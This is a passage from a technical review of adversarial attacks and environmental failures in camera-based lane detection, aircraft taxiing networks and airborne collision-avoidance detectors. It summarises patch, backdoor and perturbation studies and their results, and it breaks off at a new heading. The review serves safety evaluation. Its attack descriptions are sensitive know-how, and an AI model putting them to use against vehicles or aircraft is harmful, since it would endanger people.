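Researchers often score lane detectors by accuracy, the share of sampled points on a line that the network places within 20 pixels of their true positions. If a network puts both lines 15 pixels too far left, its accuracy is 100 percent, but the planned path also moves 15 pixels left. If it puts the left line 25 pixels too far left and the right line 25 pixels too far right, its accuracy is zero, but the midpoint between them is still correct. The score also gives distant points the same weight as nearby ones, which matter more for steering.

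Sato and Chen (2022), in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models*, compared accuracy with the farthest a simulated car strayed from the lane center in one second. They ran four detectors on 100 clips of real driving, with and without digitally added patches:

| Detector | Accuracy, no attack | Deviation, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Deviation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
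| SCNN | 93% | 0.21 m | 68% | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 92% | 0.18 m | 60% | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 0.20 m | 59% | 0.38 m |
| LaneATT | 89% | 0.21 m | 51% | 0.72 m |

Without an attack, PolyLaneNet was much less accurate than the other lane detectors but kept the car about as close to the center. Under attack, it had the second-lowest accuracy but the smallest deviation, so choosing a detector by accuracy would have ruled it out.

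Sato and Chen also calculated, for each detector, the correlation across clips between accuracy and the car's deviation from the lane center. Without an attack, it ranged from −0.57 to −0.65, meaning that the car stayed closer to the center when accuracy was higher. They suggest that pursuing accuracy may have made driving worse, but this appears to be a misreading of the negative correlation. Under attack, the correlations were only −0.27 to +0.08, so accuracy explained at most about 7 percent of the variation in deviation. Accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide to how a given detector would steer in ordinary clips, but not under attack.

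The proposed replacement for lane accuracy takes the network's output for one image, assumes perfect lane detection for the next half second, and records how far the car strays. Under attack, this measure correlated at 0.93 to 0.97 with the deviation in the full simulation, and it needs far less computing. Average precision for runway boxes has a weakness similar to that of lane accuracy.

### What later systems change

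Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, tested a much later version of OpenPilot in simulation. They injected steering errors based on those Sato's group had reported, rather than displaying a patch. With no safeguards active, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in all 120 runs. A simulated driver with a 2.5-second reaction time prevented 48 percent of these accidents, and one with a 1-second reaction time prevented 77.5 percent. The slower driver, limits on steering and speed commands, and emergency braking that used an independent sensor together prevented 53 percent.

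These figures weaken Tesla's argument that the driver is a sufficient safeguard. They do not show that a patch would still mislead the newer network, because the researchers supplied the errors themselves. OpenPilot also crashed in 12 of 120 runs without an attack, ten of them when the car ahead braked suddenly.

A network's mistake may also have no effect on how the complete system drives. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested simulated patches on three driving programs released in 2021 and 2022. Some patches misled the networks, but other software overrode the steering. Two of the programs compare the planned path with the next GPS point on the route and steer toward that point if the two differ too much. Attacks that stopped the car often worked across programs, while attacks on steering needed more tailoring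 to each program. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused detection failures more than 70 percent of the time without affecting how the full system drove.

Researchers have also studied attacks that go beyond road markings. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) describes a backdoor planted in a lane detector, which traffic cones triggered in 57 of 100 photographs taken on closed roads. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) targets networks that build a map of the road as the car drives. *Off the Rails* (2026) describes patches meant to cause collisions. The patches succeeded against four recent driving networks on one recorded drive, while a random pattern had no consistent effect.

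Ordinary marks can cause similar failures. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added shadows, reflections, tire marks and other misleading features to simulated roads. Lane-detection accuracy fell by only 5.27 percent on average, but in closed-loop simulations, OpenPilot and another driving system made wrong decisions that led to accidents.

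In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that real-world testing was limited. The Tesla and OpenPilot experiments showed how the attacks work on software from 2018 and 2019. Neither those experiments nor the newer simulations can show whether a current production car would fail in the same way.

### Why these cars were vulnerable

The cars relied heavily on painted lines and had little to check them against. Keen Lab concluded that the Tesla it tested steered only by the lines the camera detected. Sato and colleagues noted that Level 2 systems generally lacked lidar and detailed road maps, either of which might have exposed a false lane.

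The camera was also low and close to the markings. The largest patch in the main OpenPilot tests was 5.4 meters wide and 36 meters long. If it starts 7 meters ahead of a camera that is 1.2 meters above the road, points straight ahead and has a focal length of 900 pixels, its near edge spans about 690 pixels (900 × 5.4 / 7). Its length covers about 130 pixels of image height (900 × 1.2 × (1/7 − 1/43)). On a runway three kilometers away, the same patch would be about five pixels wide and two pixels high, even with the 3,000-pixel focal length used in the landing examples. Following a taxiway centerline by camera is much more like the car's situation.

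Public roads also made the attack easier to prepare. Sato and colleagues assumed that an attacker could buy or rent the same car model, record the target road and return later to place the patch. Airports restrict access to their pavement, which makes such an attack harder, but tire rubber, worn paint and pavement repairs can still leave misleading marks.

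## Can a taxiing aircraft be led off the centerline?

In simulation, small changes to camera images have led a taxiing aircraft off the pavement, and shadows, dim light and ordinary painted lines have led it off the centerline. Nearly all the evidence comes from TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for a program of DARPA, the US military research agency. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes TaxiNet as a simple prototype "not intended for deployment".

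### From image to steering command

TaxiNet uses a forward-facing camera on the right wing. From each image, a network estimates the cross-track error p in meters and the heading error θ (the angle to the centerline) in degrees, and a conventional controller turns them into a steering angle φ. In the version that Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, built for proofs using computer-generated images, the steering law is:

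φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

In the flight simulator X-Plane, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, taxis at 5 meters per second along a runway at Grant County International Airport. If right counts as positive, the aircraft steers 0.74 degrees to the left when it is one meter to the right of the centerline and parallel to it.

This small version reduces each image to 8 × 16 pixels, as Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) describe in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the rest to a 128 × 256 pixel grayscale image, and divides that into squares of 16 × 16 pixels. Each square becomes one pixel, whose brightness is the average of the 16 brightest pixels in the square. The software then shifts all the values so that they average 0.5, which helps the network work in different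 lighting.

The reduction preserves bright paint and suppresses dark marks. A white line needs to cover only 16 of a square's 256 pixels to have its full effect, whereas a dark stain on plain pavement must cover more than 240 before the square darkens at all. The reduced image gives the network only 128 inputs, few enough for verification software to analyze. Researchers still use this small network to study verification, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a version of it as a benchmark.

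### What a biased estimate does

Katz and colleagues model the aircraft's motion with two updates per time step Δt:

p ← p + vΔt sin θ
θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

Here v is the speed, 5 meters per second, and L is the distance between the front and back wheels, 5 meters. The aircraft stops drifting sideways only when θ is zero, and stops turning only when φ is zero. Suppose the network reports the heading correctly but gives the cross-track error as p + b, where b is a constant bias. Setting θ and φ to zero gives the place where the aircraft settles:

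0 = −0.74(p + b), so p = −b

A network that estimates the aircraft's position 2 meters too far right therefore makes the aircraft settle 2 meters left of the centerline. With these equations, the aircraft covers about 95 percent of that distance in 15 seconds. The TaxiNet studies usually count the aircraft as off the pavement when it is 10 meters from the centerline, so only a steady bias larger than that would take it off. Boeing's requirement allows only 1.5 meters, so any larger steady bias violates it.

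A constant heading bias of c degrees has a similar effect. The aircraft settles at p = −(0.44/0.74)c, or about 0.6 meters off the centerline per degree of bias, so a heading bias alone would have to reach about 17 degrees to move it 10 meters off.

The 10-meter limit is generous because the simulated aircraft taxis on a runway. On a taxiway 15 meters wide, an aircraft whose outer wheels are 6 meters apart would have only 4.5 meters to spare on each side.

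Changing the bias over time barely helps an attacker in this simple model, because the steering is well damped and returns the aircraft to its path with almost no overshoot. For small angles, cross-track errors of at most b can push an aircraft that starts on the centerline only about 1 percent farther than b, whatever their timing. An aircraft that responds more slowly could swing farther.

A bias that varies with position is more dangerous because tests near the centerline can miss it. Suppose the network reports 0.2p + 2 instead of the true position p. On the centerline, its error is 2 meters. But the aircraft settles where 0.2p + 2 = 0, which is 10 meters to the left, and the error there is 10 meters. If the reported position moves right as the aircraft moves left, the controller keeps steering farther from the centerline, and the aircraft never settles.

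### Searching for a sequence of altered images

Julian and colleagues looked for disturbances that would take the simulated aircraft off the pavement. Their method, adaptive stress testing, treats the simulator as a black box and searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure.

The camera supplied one image per second. For each one, a verification tool called Marabou calculated the change to the 128 pixels that would push the steering command as far as possible in a chosen direction, with no pixel changing by more than ε. The search therefore had to choose only a strength and a direction for each image, rather than 128 separate pixel values. The researchers assumed that the disturbances were independent and that their strengths followed a normal distribution centered on zero, so weak disturbances counted as more likely than strong ones:

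maximize ∏ₜ P(εₜ), subject to the aircraft going more than 10 meters off the centerline

Here P(εₜ) is the likelihood of the disturbance to image t. One version of the search used a tree of possible sequences and ran more simulations on the promising branches. Another used a network trained to choose disturbances from any starting position.

In 400 runs without disturbances from random starting points, the aircraft was on average 0.29 meters from the centerline after 20 seconds, and never more than about a meter. When a tree search chose the disturbances, with only full strength to the left or right as options, the aircraft stayed on the pavement at ε = 0.027 but left it after 26 images at 0.028 and after 11 at 0.04.

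As a baseline, the team tried 5,000 random disturbances per image instead of using Marabou, and kept the most effective one. At ε = 0.035, the random disturbances never moved the aircraft more than 5 meters from the centerline, while Marabou's took it off the pavement.

At 0.04, pushing constantly to the left was enough to take the aircraft off the pavement. At 0.035 it was not, but the search found that the aircraft would still leave the pavement if it first turned right and then sharply left. The calculation that timing barely matters assumes that the size of the error doesn't depend on where the aircraft is, but in these runs the disturbances had much more effect when the aircraft crossed the centerline in a gap between painted dashes. When the researchers repeated the attack from different points along the runway, the aircraft left the pavement only if it crossed at a gap. Julian and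 colleagues also used a different steering law and X-Plane's more detailed model of the aircraft.

Taxiway centerlines are normally continuous, so this weakness may matter less on a real taxiway, unless the paint has worn away. The disturbances also darkened the lines at the edge of the pavement, which suggests the network relied on those too.

The "most likely" failure depends heavily on the assumptions, including that disturbances are independent from one second to the next. Real disturbances seldom are, since a worn line stays worn and a shadow moves slowly. The search could also miss more likely failures. With six options instead of two at ε = 0.035, it returned a much less likely sequence, even though the six included the original two. The study is good evidence that small disturbances can take this simulated aircraft off the pavement, but it does not show how often that would happen.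 The attack is digital, because it changes the reduced 128-pixel image directly, and many different full-size scenes could produce the same reduced image.

### Shadows, poor light and runway intersections

Fremont and colleagues searched for failures that weather and lighting could cause. They used VerifAI, a toolkit for finding and diagnosing failures in machine-learning systems, to test a version of TaxiNet from Boeing. Boeing did not at first tell the university team which images it had used for training, so the team did not know where to expect gaps.

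Each simulated run lasted 30 seconds. VerifAI varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and heading. The aircraft could start up to 8 meters off the centerline, and had to come within 1.5 meters of it in the first ten seconds and stay there. In more than 4,000 random runs, the aircraft met this requirement 55.2 percent of the time and left the runway 9.1 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates, the aircraft met the requirement every time, so the network caused the failures, not the controller.

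The aircraft performed poorly in the dim light of early morning and erratically on clear afternoons. Its own shadow entered the image shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When the team turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic behavior disappeared, which is strong evidence that the shadow caused it.

The worst failures occurred about 1,450 meters along the runway, where another runway crosses it and interrupts the centerline and edge markings. The aircraft veered completely off there. A simulated tire mark had a negligible effect, so the team dropped it from the tests. This result provides little evidence about marks optimized to mislead the network.

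The researchers then retrained the network on new images from the simulator, keeping the number of images the same:

| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread sample of conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images near the runway's start and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

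Retraining on varied conditions removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. Extra intersection images kept the aircraft on the runway at intersections, but it still typically strayed by several meters, and it performed worse elsewhere than with the other retrained networks. In a separate attempt, the team added intersection images to further train the network that had been retrained on random conditions. Its success rate fell from 82 to 73 percent, so fixing one known failure can create others.

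### Finding every unsafe starting point

Random runs can miss rare failures. Reachability analysis calculates a backward reachable tube, the set of all starting states from which the aircraft would leave the runway within a given time. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty and Bansal, 2022) applied this method to TaxiNet. The study used 101 values each for cross-track error, heading error and distance along the runway, which gave about a million combinations. For each combination, X-Plane produced the camera image, and the network and controller produced the steering command.

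Let l(x) = 10 − |p| be the distance left before the aircraft in state x reaches the edge. The smallest margin V that it will have from time t onward is:

V(x, t) = min[l(x), V(x′, t + Δt)]

Here x′ is the aircraft's next state under the steering command. Software computes V backward from the final time, and every state with V ≤ 0 is unsafe. The researchers solved a continuous version of this discrete calculation. The method needs only one image per state instead of a new series of images for every run. Its accuracy depends on the simulator and the grid spacing, so the result is an approximation rather than a proof.

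The researchers compared this tube with the one for a network that made no errors. The real network added unsafe states mainly near the runway edges. Its errors were unusually large when the aircraft was close to an edge and pointed away from the centerline, where the image showed little of the runway and the aircraft had the least room to recover.

In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024) extended the simulations to five runways, three times of day, and clear or overcast skies. In one morning case, the network mistook a well-lit marking at the side of the runway for the centerline, and the aircraft steered toward it and left the runway. At night, the same marking was too dim to mislead the network, and the aircraft taxied successfully. From another starting point, the aircraft left the runway at night,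 because darkness hid the centerline, but not in the morning.

The aircraft's shadow had little effect in this study. This does not contradict the VerifAI result, because the two teams tested different versions of the network. The small version's use of the brightest pixels in each square may have reduced the shadow's effect, since a shadow has to cover nearly all of a square to darken it.

The size of the network's error did not reliably predict whether the aircraft would stay on the runway. The aircraft recovered from some states with large errors but left the runway from some with small ones. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore trained a second network to recognize images from unsafe states, whether or not the position estimate was wrong. They set it to catch 99.5 percent of these images. It caught an average of 99.2 percent on evening images, which it had not trained on, but at San Francisco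 it also raised so many false alarms that it was right only about 70 percent of the time. Slowing the aircraft after each warning reduced the unsafe share of starting states from 25.75 to 14.83 percent. Retraining TaxiNet on the failures instead reduced the unsafe set by 20 percent, but the aircraft still failed in Atlanta, where another runway joined from the right.

### Random noise and worst-case errors

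In *SAVER*, Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) tested how well the simulated aircraft could follow the centerline with random noise in every pixel of the reduced image. The aircraft started 5 meters off the centerline, at an angle of 10 degrees. After taxiing 100 meters, it had to be within 1 meter of the centerline with a probability of at least 90 percent. It missed that goal in a test of 381 runs, and the team had to widen the limit to 2.25 meters to be 99.9 percent confident of reaching the required probability. With perfect estimates, the motion equations put the aircraft within about 0.1 meters, so most of the deviation came from the network's errors on noisy images. Deviations this size would break Boeing's requirement but are far too small to take the aircraft off the runway.

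Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, modeled worst-case errors in the network's position and heading estimates rather than the images themselves. They measured the network's errors on simulated test images and set limits wide enough to contain a chosen share of them. They then let the errors take the most harmful values within those limits at every moment for 20 seconds. An aircraft that started on the centerline stayed on the runway when the limits covered 99.68 percent of the observed errors, but not when they covered 99.7 percent. Other settings for the steering law kept it on the runway at 99.7 percent, so a better controller can compensate for some of a network's mistakes.

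This result is stronger than one based on random noise because it covers errors that persist or change at the worst time. But the error limits come from unaltered images, so an attack could cause larger errors.

### How taxiing compares with driving

As of December 2026, no physical attack on a taxiing network appears to have been published. The car experiments suggest how one might work, because TaxiNet also follows painted markings and the versions studied steer using only a camera. The stickers that led a Tesla into the oncoming lane exploited its dependence on markings, and a side line misled TaxiNet for the same reason.

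The camera is also close to the pavement. Suppose it is 3 meters up, points straight ahead and has a focal length of 900 pixels. The largest road patch in the main OpenPilot tests would be about 490 pixels wide at its near edge and 210 pixels high if it started 10 meters ahead, before the image is downsized. Distance therefore protects a taxiing aircraft much less than it protects an aircraft on approach.

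Restricted access to airport pavement does not protect against the failures at intersections and side markings, because those markings belong there.

Lower speed gives people more time to react. In the quickest failure Julian and colleagues reported, the aircraft took about 11 seconds to leave the pavement, while the OpenPilot patch moved a car out of its lane in less than one second on average. An airliner's crew might have less time than the simulated Cessna's, because an airliner may taxi twice as fast or faster and has less room on a taxiway. A taxiing aircraft can also stop, unlike an aircraft on approach. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a design in which monitoring software orders the aircraft to slow down or halt if it might leave the runway.

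Pilots and airport maps add further checks. Boeing (2025) tested automatic taxiing on a real Caravan at a NASA site in California, with pilots on board and digital taxi instructions that included maps. The company expects pilots to monitor the system constantly, as they do an autopilot. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has also demonstrated experimental taxiing systems based on machine learning in a joint project with EASA.

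An aircraft can use a map to detect a false line only if it can determine its own position accurately enough to compare the line with the map. In simulated cars, GPS-based rules corrected the steering, but Wong and colleagues found that a patch attack on one curve failed even when they turned those rules off.

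## Can an approaching aircraft be hidden from a collision-avoidance camera?

A taxiing aircraft can check its camera against an airport map, but no map shows where other aircraft will be. *ClairVoyanDAA* (Sarieddine, Bach and colleagues, 2026) reports that certified detect-and-avoid designs combine several sensors to detect them, including radar and systems that rely on the other aircraft to cooperate. Many small drones cannot carry radar, so they rely more on cameras.

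As of December 2026, no one appears to have published an attack, digital or physical, on a network that looks for intruders from an aircraft in flight. These networks miss aircraft even without an attack, especially intruders below the horizon, which the camera sees against the ground.

### From detection to maneuver

*AirTrack* (Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues, 2022) describes a detection and tracking system from Carnegie Mellon University. It takes two successive images at full resolution, since shrinking them could erase a distant aircraft. One network estimates how the background has shifted between them, so that software can cancel the camera's motion. A second network marks possible aircraft, a third searches again in small crops around the four strongest candidates, and a fourth rejects crops that don't contain an aircraft. Tracking software then links each detection to one in the previous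 image.

Tracking compensates for many missed detections. On recorded encounters and the team's own flights, AirTrack found only 46 percent of the aircraft in individual images, yet in 96 percent of encounters it tracked the intruder for at least three seconds before it came within 2,000 feet (about 610 meters). An attacker would therefore have to hide an aircraft in nearly every image for many seconds. If a pattern made the network miss the aircraft in 90 percent of images, independently each time, the chance of missing it for five straight seconds at eight images per second would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 percent. Real misses are not independent, however, because the same background or pattern can make the network miss the aircraft in image after image.

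A camera measures direction well but has to infer distance. A Cessna at 2 kilometers is as wide in the image as a Boeing 737 at about 6.5 kilometers. AirTrack's network learns to estimate distance from appearance. Its median error stayed within 15 percent out to 1.5 kilometers, which is the limit in an ASTM standard for small drones.

Software can also estimate the time to closest approach, T, without knowing the intruder's size. If the box around the intruder grows from area a₁ to area a₂ in time Δt, then:

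T = Δt / (√(a₂ / a₁) − 1)

Small pixel errors can greatly change the estimated time to collision. In the illustrative camera, which has a focal length of 3,000 pixels, an aircraft with an 11-meter wingspan that is 2 kilometers away and closing at 100 meters per second grows from 16.5 to 17.4 pixels wide in one second. This correctly gives 19 seconds to collision. If the second box is half a pixel too narrow, and its height is wrong in the same proportion, the estimate becomes 45 seconds. Comparing images five seconds apart reduces the error to about 1.5 seconds, but uses up five seconds of warning.

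Finally, a controller chooses the maneuver. Many research controllers imitate ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems that look up the best climb or descent in a precomputed table. *Vision-based Non-Cooperative Intruder Detect and Avoid using Deep Learning Techniques* describes a network that learns to choose a maneuver directly from the intruder's position in the image.

### How much of the intruder the camera can see

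At 2 kilometers, the aircraft is only 16.5 pixels wide, which limits both the detector and anyone trying to mislead it. Seen head-on, most of that width is the front edge of the wing, which is well under one pixel high. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) calculated that AirTrack needs about 14 pixels across an intruder's frontal diagonal to track it with 95 percent probability. They derived this figure from a helicopter, and an aircraft with thin wings may need to be closer to be tracked as reliably.

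A one-meter pattern on the Cessna would cover 1.5 pixels at this distance. The pattern would look larger as the aircraft approached, and the avoidance maneuver determines how close the aircraft can get before detection comes too late. Suppose two light aircraft fly toward each other at the same height, each at 50 meters per second, and one must climb 50 meters at 8 meters per second. The climb takes 6.25 seconds, during which the aircraft get 625 meters closer. At that distance the pattern is still less than five pixels wide. It could change the average color of those pixels, as ordinary camouflage does, but they would preserve little of the detail that an adversarial patch relies on. A longer lens would show both the pattern and the aircraft in more detail.

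An approaching aircraft's small size hides it better than paint does. Kapoor and colleagues put the reliable detection range for their six-rotor drone at 287 meters. An aircraft flying at 50 meters per second toward a hovering drone of that size would cover that distance in less than six seconds.

### Weather, light and simulated collisions

Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023) measured how ordinary conditions affect detection in *AVOIDDS*. They generated 72,000 images in the X-Plane simulator, divided equally among six types of cloud cover, three types of intruder aircraft and four US regions, at random times between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. They trained a YOLO detector on 64,800 of the images and tested it on the rest. Its average precision was 0.979 for intruders within 150 meters but 0.714 beyond 500 meters.

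The team then tested the detector in a closed-loop simulation of 8,640 encounters. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Every encounter would have ended in a near mid-air collision without avoiding action, but only 14.3 percent did with the detector.

| Condition | Average precision | Near-collision rate |
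|---|---|---|
| All | 0.866 | 14.3% |
| Clear sky | 0.856 | 15.8% |
| High cirrus cloud | 0.900 | 13.4% |
| Stratus cloud | 0.783 | 14.2% |
| Palo Alto | 0.900 | 14.4% |
| Oshkosh | 0.813 | 14.0% |
| Late afternoon | 0.846 | 14.9% |
| Cessna Skyhawk | 0.750 | 15.7% |
| King Air C90 | 0.852 | 13.2% |
| Boeing 737-800 | 0.983 | 14.1% |

Detection was worse under clear skies than under most types of cloud. The researchers suggest that pale cloud makes an aircraft stand out, or that aircraft blend into the terrain when the air is clear.

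Better detection was only loosely associated with fewer near-collisions overall. The Boeing was much easier to detect than the King Air, but near-collisions with it were no less common. Stratus had the lowest detection score of any cloud type but an average near-collision rate. Many of the differences between rates could be due to chance, since the standard error for each cloud type is about 0.9 percentage points.

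Distance may explain part of the mismatch. About 63 percent of the images show an intruder within 500 meters, but the simulated aircraft typically start about 5 kilometers apart and close at up to 140 meters per second. At 500 meters, a head-on pair has about four seconds before collision. The overall score therefore mostly measures detection at distances that leave little time to react.

The simulator also makes the task easier. Once the network detects an intruder, the aircraft obtains the intruder's true position by interrogating it, so the results leave out errors in the camera's range estimate. The images also include no fog, rain or night scenes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), which studies fog-aware training, notes that developers evaluate most drone detectors in clear air. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking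 under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites evidence that analyzing several frames together can help when visibility is poor.

### Training for the misses that matter

Missing an intruder for one second may be harmless at 5 kilometers and disastrous at 700 meters. Ordinary training doesn't take account of this. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, from the same Stanford group, estimated the future danger ρ of detecting or missing an intruder in each state s, which includes the difference in height and the time left. They then gave each state a weight:

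w(s) = ρ(s, missed) − ρ(s, detected)

The weight is small when the intruder is far away, because the network will have more chances to detect it. It is also small when a collision is unavoidable, because detection no longer helps. It peaks when there is just enough time to escape. The researchers generated more training images from states with large weights. They also added the danger to the training loss L, where p̂ is the network's confidence that an aircraft is present and λ sets the importance of danger relative to ordinary accuracy:

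minimize L + λ[p̂ ρ(s, detected) + (1 − p̂) ρ(s, missed)]

In 1,000 simulated encounters, changing the training images reduced near-collisions by 33 percent compared with ordinary training. Using both methods reduced them by 37 percent, so most of the benefit came from the choice of images. The share of intruder aircraft found in a general set of test images barely changed, from 38 to 39 percent, so a standard accuracy test would not have shown the improvement.

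The researchers did not test attacks, but their weights also indicate when an attack would do the most harm. An attacker would need to hide an intruder only from before the last chance to avoid a collision until that chance had passed, not for the whole approach.

### ViSafe in flight

ViSafe extends AirTrack to several cameras and adds automatic avoidance. It flew on a six-rotor drone with a 1.6-kilogram camera and computer unit underneath. One filter smooths the intruder's direction and another its distance, because the distance estimates are much noisier. The controller then calculates a safety value h from the distance D, the minimum permitted distance Dₘᵢₙ and the rate at which D is changing:

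h = c + Dₘᵢₙⁿ − Dⁿ − k(dD/dt)

The constants c, n and k are positive. A negative h means the aircraft are safely apart, and h rises as they get closer or approach each other faster. The controller makes the smallest change to the planned flight that satisfies dh/dt ≤ −rh, where r is another positive constant. The closer h gets to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to rise. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the cameras always supply accurate information and never miss the intruder. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that real cameras do not meet this condition.

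The flight tests at two US sites included head-on, overtaking and crossing encounters, with closing speeds of up to 144 kilometers per hour. The drones broke the separation limit in all 17 runs without avoidance, and in four runs with ViSafe. The fastest head-on encounters, in which a winged drone approached at 30 meters per second, caused no violations, but there were only two of them.

All four failures occurred with the intruder below the horizon. In the three types of encounter that the team flew both ways, ViSafe failed in four of six runs with the intruder below the horizon and in none of six with it above. The team also ran 12,000 simulated encounters in ten combinations of weather and lighting, processing the simulated images on the real onboard computer. ViSafe failed in 91 percent of runs below the horizon and 10 percent above. These results do not support the paper's claim that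 ViSafe "consistently ensures self-separation across diverse scenarios".

The researchers attribute the failures to rapidly changing backgrounds, which break the track, and to biases the network learned from its training images. In the Amazon recordings used for training, 80 percent of the intruders are above the horizon. AirTrack had already shown the same weakness in 2022, when it detected 59 percent of intruders above the horizon and 36 percent of those below it. An intruder could exploit this weakness by approaching from below, without using an adversarial pattern.

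### The nearest evidence from attacks

The closest thing to a direct attack is a search for scenes that make AirTrack fail. In *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025), a language model chose among 1,440 combinations of background, season, time of day, cloud and weather. An image generator drew each scene, and the researchers animated it with recorded aircraft tracks. The search found failures faster than random choice. It was entirely digital and changed the scene rather than the intruder's appearance. Some failures may also reflect oddities in the generated images.

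Several groups have tried to hide parked aircraft from overhead cameras. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues digitally placed patches on aircraft in satellite and aerial images. A patch one-tenth as wide and high as the box around the aircraft reduced a YOLO detector's average precision to 37.8 percent, compared with 94.0 percent for random noise of the same size. Doubling the patch's width and height reduced it to 5.6 percent, but random noise of that size also reduced it to 52.3 percent by covering so much of the aircraft. Patches beside the aircraft were much less effective. The researchers did not test a printed patch.

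Later work aimed at physical attacks. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) developed patches to hide real aircraft from overhead detectors, and *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (2023) altered the surroundings instead of the target. But printed patches don't always work, and those tested in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) "completely failed" to cause errors.

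Results from overhead imagery are weak evidence about whether an intruder in flight can be hidden. The overhead camera sees the broad upper surface of a stationary aircraft, while a collision-avoidance camera may see only a thin wing edge and a small fuselage. On an intruder 16.5 pixels wide, the smaller patch from the 2020 study would measure less than two pixels. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) cites earlier findings that patches become less effective with distance and that one fixed size does not suit targets of different apparent sizes. The Cessna in the earlier example would appear more than three times as wide at 625 meters as at 2 kilometers. An attacker also cannot mark the area around an aircraft in flight, as they could with a parked one.

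*Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets* (Wise and Plested, 2022) includes aircraft in the air. Wise and Plested made a separate digital patch for each of five photographs, and the patches reduced a general object detector's average precision from almost 100 to 6.7 percent. The patches were large, and they tested each one on the photograph it was made for, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a patch could hide a moving aircraft.

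The strongest evidence that an attack can work on distant targets comes from the Dutch research organization TNO. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) used videos of ground vehicles 1 to 4.5 kilometers away. They computed one faint perturbation (ε = 8/255) covering the whole image from daytime infrared videos at 1,500 meters. It reduced average precision from 0.55 to 0.07 at the other distances, while random noise of the same strength had almost no effect. In a separate test with visible light, a perturbation computed from two types of vehicle reduced the score for seven other types by an average of 75 percent.

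This attack was white-box and digital, and an attacker would need access to the camera or its video stream. It works at different distances because it alters the same number of pixels however small the vehicle looks, whereas paint on an intruder covers fewer pixels as the intruder gets farther away. The perturbation also depended on the sensor, since one computed for visible light reduced the infrared detectors' scores by only 2 to 7 percent. Van Lier and colleagues did not test detectors that combine several frames, such as AirTrack.

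An operator might become suspicious if a detector stopped finding anything at all. That safeguard would be weaker in the air, where an empty sky is normal.

### False intruders

Detecting an aircraft that isn't there can cause a needless climb, descent or turn. Corso and colleagues assumed this reduces efficiency but does not affect the risk of collision. That is reasonable in their simulator, which contains only one other aircraft, but in busy airspace or near the ground a needless maneuver could create a new danger. Kapoor and colleagues found that false detections often disrupted ViSafe's controller, and they used filtering to remove most of them.

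AirTrack's final network filters out false detections, reducing them from 0.0111 to 0.0018 per image, but it also lowered the share of aircraft found from 48 to 46 percent. At ten images per second, the lower rate still amounts to about 65 false detections per hour, although several may come from the same object. Frequent false alerts could lead pilots to ignore real ones.

Unfamiliar conditions can increase false detections more than misses. Smyers and colleagues trained a second network on 6,944 images of Palo Alto that included no heavy cloud or late-afternoon light. On the full test set, it found 93 percent of the intruders, compared with 91 percent for the main network. But only 88 percent of its detections were correct, compared with 99.7 percent for the main network, and its figure fell to 77 percent in the late afternoon. It also had more near-collisions in the simulator, 16.5 percent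 compared with 14.3 percent. The second network had about a tenth as many training images, so the narrow range of conditions may not be the only cause.

Creating a false intruder might be easier for an attacker than hiding a real one. To hide an aircraft, the attacker must control how it looks throughout the critical seconds, while a false alarm needs only something in view that resembles an aircraft long enough for the system to start tracking it. Nobody appears to have tested false intruders on an airborne system either.

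## Can a drone that follows a target be misled?

A drone that follows a person usually sees its target from within 20 meters, which is closer than a collision-avoidance camera usually sees other aircraft. Researchers have misled commercial drones outdoors at that range.

### How the drone keeps its distance

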